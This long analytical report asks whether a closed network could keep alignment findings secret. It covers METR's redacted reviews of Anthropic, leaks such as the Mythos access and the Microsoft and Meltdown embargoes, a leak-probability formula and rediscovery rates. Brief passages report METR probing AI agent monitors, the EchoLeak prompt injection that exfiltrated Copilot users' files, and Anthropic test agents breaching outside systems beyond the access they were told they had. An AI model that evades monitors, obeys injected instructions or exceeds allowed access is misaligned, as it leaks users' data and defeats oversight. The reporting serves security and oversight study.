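METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier AI models and is probably the AI industry's closest equivalent to JASON. Unlike JASON, it exists largely to inform the public. It has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the risks of Anthropic's models several times. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It thought that review was a step forward but warned that the review's methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. For another review, in March 2026, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report.

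Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company relies on such reviews because some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators and lets them publish their reasoning. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and in October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

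Five days after that announcement, METR published a review it had written under older, more restrictive terms. The review covered a section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment.

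Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

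METR had much more access for its next project, a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, it kept a small team at the company, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

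They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them, and not everyone on the team agreed with the main estimate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers could see only part of the basis for its findings. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could not describe some important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, or details of forecasts and bottlenecks. But it kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not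 discuss.

The published evidence came mostly from a combined score on many standard tests. Since October 2025 that score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could not rule out that Anthropic had barely sped up or had nearly tripled its pace.

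METR also judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Outsiders are even less able to assess this figure, because they cannot see some of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against other explanations, such as hiring.

### How private access changed the conclusions

The misalignment review is the clearest example of private evidence changing reviewers' minds. Anthropic's internal report included examples omitted from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell readers this without describing the examples.

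METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August claims about the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one private indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

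The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Private access does not always supply the decisive evidence. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from one of its models automating research. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research. METR's main contribution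 was careful reading, some of which outsiders could have done with the same report and survey results.

In all three cases the reviewers accepted Anthropic's broad conclusion that the risk was low, but found its published account too reassuring. Their criticism is the best evidence that they are independent, since a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish it, but it cannot show whether they also left anything out.

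### Dependence on access

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so Anthropic could not have closed METR by cancelling a contract, which is how the Pentagon nearly closed JASON. But METR still depends on companies for access to internal evidence, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access.

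Anthropic also had some influence over what METR studied. It could refuse individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public was left without an independent answer to an important question. This does not prove that Anthropic was hiding an embarrassing answer, and Anthropic's motive is as hard to judge as DeepMind's reasons for delaying papers.

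Hiring is another possible source of pressure. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure helps, but the problem will probably recur, because AI companies want to hire the few people who can evaluate frontier models. JASON's members have less to gain from pleasing their sponsors, since most already have successful academic careers.

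Reviewers can be useful to a company even when the public learns little. METR staff have spent three weeks at a time trying to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this. These exercises resemble JASON's work because the reviewers had a definite question and the company could act on the answer. They also tested alignment safeguards directly, so they may be a better model for a closed network than a broad verdict on whether a company is safe.

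### Trusting a verdict without its evidence

Anthropic argues for confidential review because the alternative may be no outside scrutiny. It will not publish everything about how it trains models, and some of that information could help a reckless competitor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions about the acceleration matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made the conclusions harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons mattered more, as with other capability insights.

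METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Cotra, a METR researcher, had already objected to this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), a personal essay published that September. Cotra argued that an auditor can check accounts against agreed rules, but someone evaluating the risk of losing control of AI has to make difficult scientific judgments, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring that risk. Outsiders might have to trust that the evaluator is not lying, but in Cotra's view they should not also have to trust that those judgments are right.

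Cotra gives three reasons for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Publication brings in scientists who don't work for an AI company and have less to gain from rapid development. It helps outsiders tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. It also lets companies learn from one another, because competitors face social and legal obstacles to exchanging detailed information in private. She says people who tried to set up private sharing of safety evidence between laboratories found it very difficult. The third reason counts most directly against a closed network, although the Frontier Model Forum's members have at least managed to exchange reports of attacks.

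When a developer publishes its safety argument, readers can compare outside reviewers' objections with the original, which they cannot do with the redacted parts of METR's assessment. For example, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, claiming that its models lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly pursue aims that the developers did not intend. In 2026, outside reviewers examined the case using Assurance 2.0, a method for testing such arguments, and raised substantial new concerns about how far it applied and whether it could support decisions. They also recommended what information developers should supply in future, so publishing an argument does not guarantee that reviewers have all they need.

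Cotra is right about science, because other researchers cannot test a redacted estimate of algorithmic progress, find mistakes in it or use it in later work. A confidential verdict can still help a regulator or customer decide how much to believe a company, especially if the reviewer has publicly disagreed with that company before. A few cleared reviewers could therefore help outsiders judge whether the members of a closed network were behaving responsibly, but they could not replace the many readers who would otherwise look for errors in its research.

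Some redactions leave readers in a better position than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in May 2026, states at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers still have to believe that statement, but they know how much of the argument they are missing. In the November assessment, METR told readers that they were missing most of the best evidence.

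### Keeping the reviewers' secrets

Developers also worry that reviewers will leak what they see or lose it to thieves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a stalemate in which companies restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information they need. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on 39 experts, including AI company staff, and had Google's support.

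It identifies seven kinds of risk, including theft of a model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended. A matrix rates the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, which range from asking a model questions to inspecting its internal workings, training data and computers. A company could use the ratings to demand stricter precautions for riskier access. The ratings reflect the participants' judgment because there are few publicly known incidents from which to calculate them. Recommended precautions include giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a set date.

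METR already follows some of this advice. In February 2026 it described a system with six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only part of the staff may see. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can read its answers. New staff practise responding to awkward questions, because even denying that METR has access to one model can give away its access to another. Staff keep a log of slips and near misses, but METR did not say how many it contained, so the description doesn't show how well the system works.

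In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key from METR and used it to run up charges on publicly available models. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has increased its spending on security. A nonprofit that holds secrets from several leading developers will remain an attractive target. Reviewers who work inside each company, as METR's did at Anthropic, may need to take away less material, but they also become more dependent on their hosts.

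RUSI's seven categories all cover things that might go wrong for the developer or its models once outsiders have access. They don't cover a developer dropping a planned check or redacting the evidence behind a conclusion, though both happened during METR's work at Anthropic.

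## How do closed technical groups leak?

In May 2026, attackers tried to get into METR through a connection it had exposed by mistake. A month earlier, outsiders had gained access to one of Anthropic's most closely guarded models with help from someone at a contractor.

### A contractor's access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access so they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group in a private chat channel, whose members collect information about unreleased models, got into Mythos the day it was announced.

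One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group could guess where to find the model by combining this person's access with knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The theft from one supplier therefore made it easier to get in through another. The incident was partly a leak and partly a theft, because the contractor's employee had some authorised access and the others apparently had none.

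Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported two weeks later that an unauthorized group had access to Mythos. The group had been using the model regularly since launch day, reportedly not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", so it may have learned of the intrusion from journalists. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported the next day that the company had found no sign of activity beyond the supplier's systems.

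Anthropic does not seem to have published the outcome of its investigation. Its long account from the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), covers security work since early April but does not mention the intrusion. It is still unclear how many people used the model and when Anthropic shut them out. In June, after the intrusion, the company admitted 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

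David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the first partner companies probably had access. The known intrusion, however, came through a supplier's systems. A network could vet every reader and still depend on the security of the firm that hosts its files.

Anthropic could end the group's access to Mythos, but nobody can revoke an alignment finding once outsiders have learned it. The company had already had a smaller version of this problem before the launch, when someone mistakenly left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database. After Fortune reported them, the model's existence could not be made secret again.

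### Microsoft's warnings to security companies

Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Active Protections Program to tell selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. Members sign non-disclosure agreements, and each secret needs to last only until the fix is out. Microsoft has confirmed one leak and investigated another, even though these conditions are easier than those a network for alignment findings would face.

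On 13 March 2012, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows remote desktop feature. Two days later it became aware of public code that used the flaw to crash machines. Wee (2012) announced in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match information Microsoft had given its partners. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, said the code even contained data he had written for his own report. Seven weeks after the code appeared, Microsoft (2012) said that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, had broken its agreement, and expelled it from the partner program. Microsoft did not explain how it had traced the leak, but the copied material probably helped, and a member who had described the flaw in his own words would have been harder to catch.

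The second case concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Dustin Childs, who works on threats at the security company Trend Micro, said that partners received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. Attacks began on 7 July, and Microsoft published an incomplete fix on 8 July. Mass attacks were under way by the time a full fix arrived on 21 July. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that China-based groups, some of them working for the state, took over more than 400 servers.

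Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the notices to build the attack, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The evidence is circumstantial. The 7 July attackers cannot have worked backwards from a fix that came out a day later, but they may have found the flaws themselves. The information could also have come from a hacking contest in May, where a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, or from engineers in China. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft used such engineers to maintain the product, but it did not establish that they had any part in the attacks. Microsoft does not seem to have said publicly what its investigation found.

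Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft had limited early warnings for members in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now receive a general written description without sample attack code. Under Microsoft's current rules, they get this description six hours before the fix, while other members may get fuller guidance 24 hours or five days ahead. Alibaba and Baidu were still on Microsoft's list of partners after the change.

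The new rule deals with disclosure that a confidentiality agreement can't prevent, because Chinese members are obeying the law when they report a flaw to their government. But six hours is very little time to build a defence and send it to customers, so those customers are probably less well protected than before.

### Embargoes that ended early

In June 2017 researchers at Google told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre, which let a program read data it should not see on most modern processors. The companies agreed to say nothing until 9 January 2018, while they and operating system makers prepared fixes. They kept the secret for seven months but had to publish six days early.

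News of the flaw could leak without anyone breaking a promise. Developers of Linux, an operating system, work mostly in public, and outsiders noticed them hurrying through a large change to how the system handles memory. An AMD engineer then explained in a public message why his company's chips did not need the change, which hinted at the nature of the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, pieced the story together on 2 January, and the companies published their findings the next day.

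The work of fixing the flaws had revealed them. An alignment finding could leak in a similar way if several developers suddenly abandoned the same training method. Conjecture's rule against revealing even an interest in a published technique guards against such clues, but it would be hard to follow when the protective step visibly changes a product.

The early end also surprised defenders whom no one had warned. Intel later told Congress that it had not warned the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke.

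Another embargo failed in October 2026, over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

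Security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. An attacker who heard only that PHP had a serious flaw could have started a similar search. AI therefore makes a vague rumour more useful than it was in 2018. This is a problem for a network whose members try to hide the details of a finding while its existence becomes known.

### Staff who change employers

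porby expected secrets to escape through hiring, and AI companies hire from one another constantly. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on training models with human feedback, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. About six months later he left for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief.

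Employers have few ways to slow the spread of knowledge through staff who leave for competitors. California, home to most of the leading American developers, does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used such agreements in Britain to keep some departing researchers from competing for up to a year. A year may be long enough to protect the details of a forthcoming model, but a good idea about training can stay valuable for longer.

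Trade-secret law works best against people who copy files. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 of its files before resigning in January 2016. He started a company that Uber bought a few months later. The Google project, by then a company called Waymo, sued Uber in 2017 after a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. Uber settled the following year, giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreeing not to use its confidential information.

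Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret. He received an 18-month sentence that August, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. The stolen file was a weekly progress report that included notes on technical problems the team had solved. A senior engineer would remember much of that without a copy. Google's download records made the case possible, but they would have been no use against someone who took only what he remembered.

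### AI agents with access to files

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are another possible source of leaks. An agent that can read a member's confidential files and send messages could disclose the files without the member intending it. There seems to be no publicly documented case of an agent exposing a closed group's research this way.

Researchers have shown that an AI assistant could leak a user's files to an outsider. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider could email someone hidden instructions, and the assistant, while answering an unrelated question, could then send the outsider information from that person's files. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

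Outsiders can also use agents to break in. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary, reports that researchers at a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems that October. They reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and staff messages. A company's unpublished findings are likely to appear first in such notes and messages. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed the route the same day. It also said nobody had reached its source code or model weights. This report classes the break-in as theft, although Cathedral reported what it had done.

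During security tests, Anthropic's own agents got into the systems of three outside organisations and, in one case, accessed a working database (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). The test instructions stated that the agents had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents took place in April and that two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered the incidents until late July. If one of these agents had sent out confidential files in April, the company might have taken just as long to find out.

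Anthropic has since described cutting the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to its most sensitive systems. A closed network would also need to count automated agents as well as people, because an agent with a member's login is in effect another reader.

### A formula for exposure

How much each additional reader matters is the subject of a simple model by David Robert Grimes, a physicist. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that thousands of people could not have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer for long. He assumed that any one participant could expose the secret, on purpose or by accident, and that each had the same small chance of doing so every year. For a group of constant size, the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

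L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here N is the number of people who know the secret and p is each person's yearly chance of exposing it. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody exposes it in a year, the same calculation Conjecture made for its staff. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one person does. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks a year, and the exponential converts it into the probability of a leak over the whole period.

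He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme, PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that. The result was 4.09 in a million per person per year for PRISM, 4.20 for Tuskegee and 245 for the FBI case.

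Grimes used the lowest figure for his main results because it was the most favorable to the conspirators. If a hoax would collapse even on that assumption, his argument against it was stronger. That figure is much too optimistic for someone planning a network, so it makes sense to look at both ends of the range.

| Members | Yearly chance per person | Out within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
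|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.09 in a million | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 4.09 in a million | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| 50 | 245 in a million | 1.2% | 6% | 11% |
| 500 | 245 in a million | 11% | 44% | 68% |

The choice of estimate matters more than a tenfold change in membership. A network could have about 2,500 members and keep its five-year risk of a leak below 5% on the lower estimate, but only 42 on the higher one. Conjecture's example of a 1% risk per employee, if read as a yearly risk, is about 40 times Grimes's higher estimate.

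The most serious weakness of Grimes's study is that all three secrets in its sample came out, so it leaves out secrets that people kept. British officials, for instance, concealed their own discovery of public-key cryptography from the early 1970s until 1997. Grimes accepts that this omission could make his estimates too high, but argues that his other assumptions tend to lower them.

He has a point, because he deliberately overstated how many people knew. For PRISM he used 30,000, the NSA's entire staff, and for the FBI case he used 500, a modern figure for its forensic staff. Only 28 examiners worked on the hair analysis behind that scandal. Using 28 in his method raises the estimate to about 4 in 1,000, roughly a thousand times the figure he relied on. Because the uncertainty is so large in both directions, the model can show how risk grows with time and the number of people, but its percentages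 aren't trustworthy.

The secrets in the sample also differed from alignment findings. All three involved conduct that an insider thought was wrong, and the people who exposed them, including Edward Snowden at the NSA, acted largely for that reason. Members of an alignment network would mostly agree with keeping its secrets, which should lower the risk of exposure. But they might be able to sell a finding to a competitor, and a private sale would not count as exposure in Grimes's model.

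*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper using the same approach, calls the process memoryless. Under this assumption, the risk of a leak next year doesn't depend on how long the secret has lasted, and one person's lapse doesn't make another's more likely. But in real groups the risk rises at certain times, such as during a product launch or a wave of resignations.

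Changes in membership also affect the risk of exposure. In the original model, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this five weeks later by adding up the risk over time. The results for constant groups, including those in the table, stayed the same. Former members still know what they learned, so if a network has 50 places and replaces 10 members a year, 100 people know its oldest secrets after five years. On the higher estimate, this turnover raises the chance of exposure over those five years from 6% to about 9%.

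### How the formula compares with the cases

Microsoft's programme fits the higher estimate better than the lower one. Its first confirmed leak came within four years of its launch. For an even chance of a leak in four years, the formula requires about 46,500 people on the lower estimate and about 780 on the higher. Several dozen companies could easily have had hundreds of staff reading the warnings, but 46,500 is implausible. Like Grimes's sample, this comparison is biased because it starts from a programme that leaked. It also treats the programme as one secret, although Microsoft had sent out about 40 monthly batches by March 2012 with no earlier confirmed leak.

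The formula fits the Mythos case poorly. If 5,000 people had access, in line with Lindner's "thousands", the chance of an insider exposing it on any given day would be about 1 in 18,000 on the lower estimate and 1 in 500 on the higher. The group got in on the first day. Its members were already looking for unreleased models and presumably learned from the announcement what to look for. Grimes acknowledges that his model omits outsiders' efforts, which seem to have mattered more here than the number of authorised users.

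The processor flaws are a more encouraging comparison. If 500 people knew about them, the formula gives a 0.1% to 6.5% chance of an insider leak over seven months, which roughly fits an embargo that nearly succeeded. Outsiders ended the embargo by watching the repairs. But a single reader can be enough to cause a leak, as when Merkle's paper got out through a colleague he had asked for comments.

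A network might therefore have a fair chance of keeping a weakness secret for the months it takes to fix, provided its suppliers are secure and the repairs do not attract attention. Capability insights would have to stay secret for much longer. On the higher estimate, a network of 500 members would have about a two-in-three chance of exposing one within ten years, not counting theft or independent rediscovery.

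## How long before outsiders find the same result?

A closed network could go decades without a leak or theft and still lose its secret, because outsiders may reach the same result independently. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, invented public-key cryptography years before the American academics whose work led to the dispute of 1977. GCHQ admitted this only in December 1997, two decades after the methods became public.

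### Two secrets in cryptography

*The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces the British work to a wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories. He realised that someone receiving a message could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it and recover the message, and the sender would not need a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ took up the idea, and in 1970 he wrote two internal papers on the possibility of secure encryption without a shared secret. GCHQ has since released both papers, and The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, describes them. Ellis's own scheme was far too cumbersome to use. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973 that was essentially RSA, and a year later Malcolm Williamson found one very like Diffie and Hellman's.

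The academics made the same discoveries in the opposite order. Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, six years after Ellis's work and two years after Williamson's. RSA followed in 1977, four years after Cocks's work. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work. Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

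GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its lead. Public-key methods are most useful to people who have never met and need to communicate securely, such as a customer and a shop. Soldiers get their keys through the chain of command, so GCHQ had little need for them. Schneier thinks its mathematicians never understood the significance of their discovery, and points out that they did not think of digital signatures. The first military device to use public-key cryptography, the American STU-III telephone, dates from the 1980s. Schneier relied mainly on one newly released paper by Ellis, so GCHQ may have used the methods in ways he did not know about.

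Differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking codes, stayed out of the open literature for much longer. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM's design team had known about it by 1974. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference through the cipher. DES mixes message bits with key bits using exclusive OR (⊕). Because (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b for message bits a and b, the key bit k cancels out when the attacker compares the two messages.

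The mixed bits then go through lookup tables, which produce some differences more often than others. For one table and one input difference, only 8 of the 16 output differences can occur, and one of these comes from 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. An attacker with enough pairs can work out parts of the key by following likely differences through all 16 rounds of DES.

IBM chose the tables so that no output difference would be more common than that, and connected them so that a small difference would quickly spread to many tables. The best attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later found would have required the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. After discussions with NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design private because they would have revealed the technique.

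Outsiders began to catch up in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. IBM and NSA had already known the method for 16 years when Sean Murphy published it in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), dated July of that year, showed that the method could break a version of DES with 8 rounds instead of 16 in a few minutes on a personal computer.

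They gained much more from their lead than GCHQ did. Banks and other users of DES were protected against an attack that academics had not yet discovered. According to Coppersmith, publication would also have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography, though no public record shows how much NSA used the technique. The silence made many people suspect a hidden weakness in DES. Coppersmith helped design the cipher and wrote partly to answer that suspicion, but his account is consistent with how well the cipher's tables resist the attack.

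The secret survived even though the tables were public. Researchers studied them and worked out several of IBM's design rules without seeing what the rules were for. A visible defence therefore does not always reveal the attack it is meant to stop, although the repairs for Meltdown and Spectre gave those flaws away within months. Outsiders may also have lacked a weak cipher to practise on. In their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir credited the cipher FEAL with motivating the first version of their attack. By contrast, alignment researchers outside the large companies can download capable models and experiment on them.

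### How often two people find the same software flaw

Two famous cases can't show how long an ordinary secret lasts. Software flaws provide larger samples, because companies and brokers record when people find them. Two 2017 studies measured how often more than one party found the same flaw, and their results differed widely.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined about 200 software flaws that the software's makers had not known about. The collection came from a company that sells such flaws to governments and other customers, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before someone disclosed it or the maker accidentally removed it in an upgrade.

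*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws reported to the makers of four pieces of software. At least two parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. An earlier version of the study put the overall share at 15% to 20%, but the team lowered it after finding that many apparent duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

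Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. RAND compared a private collection of flaws with those that became public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted separate reports of the same flaw to the same company. Companies receive many reports of fairly easy-to-find flaws, and several hunters may be looking for the same reward. A broker has good reason to collect flaws that others are likely to miss.

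The studies also covered different lengths of time. RAND's rate is for a full year. Herr and colleagues could usually count a duplicate only until the company published a fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. If that period averaged three months (an assumption, since it varied), their 12.7% rate would correspond to about 42% over a full year. Herr and Ablon warned in a joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the time interval can greatly change the result.

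Both figures probably miss some rediscoveries, because neither counts flaws that a government finds and keeps for spying. Herr and colleagues mention five serious flaws held by the NSA that a group called the Shadow Brokers exposed. Someone else had already found one of the five, but the sample is far too small, and probably too unrepresentative, to give a reliable rate.

A network trying to keep a chatbot's weakness secret would probably face a situation like the one Herr and colleagues studied, where many people attack the same few products and the companies want to hear about the flaws. RAND's figure may suit a subtle result that few people are looking for.

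### What AI has changed

Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery even when both parties had used the same fuzzer, an automated tool that feeds junk data to other software until something breaks. They reasoned that attackers can also get a widely available tool. AI models are much more general than fuzzers, and millions of people use the same few. Two researchers who ask the same model to look for weaknesses in the same system may well get the same answer.

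The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how hard it has become to tell rediscovery from a leak. *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit the flaws began four days before the public announcement. The attackers may have had leaked details, heard only a rumour, or found the flaws on their own. Ezra and Zhang, who write for an investment firm, add that AI has made it easy to turn a flaw into a working attack, while companies fix flaws no faster than before.

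AI has also been used in cryptography, the field where differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic spent about $100,000 using its Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods (Willison, 2026). It told the model to look for difficult results and avoid "low hanging fruit". Many governments and companies could afford a similar search if they had access to an equally good model. The rates from 2017 are therefore probably too low for today's software, though we can't tell by how much from examples like these.

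Mathematics offers something closer to a measured rate. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mentioned them in the titles and abstracts of papers. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians solved about 1% of the top 300 each year. In the six months before December 2026, AI systems and people working with them solved 95 of the 300, including 32 of the top 100. The yearly rate per problem rose to between 38% and 95%, depending on the rank of the problem. (These are rates, so at 60% a year, a given problem would have about a 45% chance of falling within the year.)

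This is indirect evidence about secrets because Binder measured how soon somebody first solves a problem. A mathematical problem comes with a clear statement, and a computer can often check the proof. Outsiders usually don't know what question a secret alignment finding answers, and they may need weeks of experiments to check their own answer. AI companies also put extra effort into the most famous problems, but nobody would make a similar effort to rediscover a result they had never heard of.

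A count of solved problems also leaves out the failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. About 63% of those results were full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried. So even a very capable model might miss any particular withheld finding in a single search. But each result used only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so an outsider could try a great many questions.

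Binder credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models. Anthropic would be an obvious member of a closed network for alignment findings. Knowing how far outsiders' models lag behind members' models would therefore help us estimate how soon outsiders would rediscover a finding.

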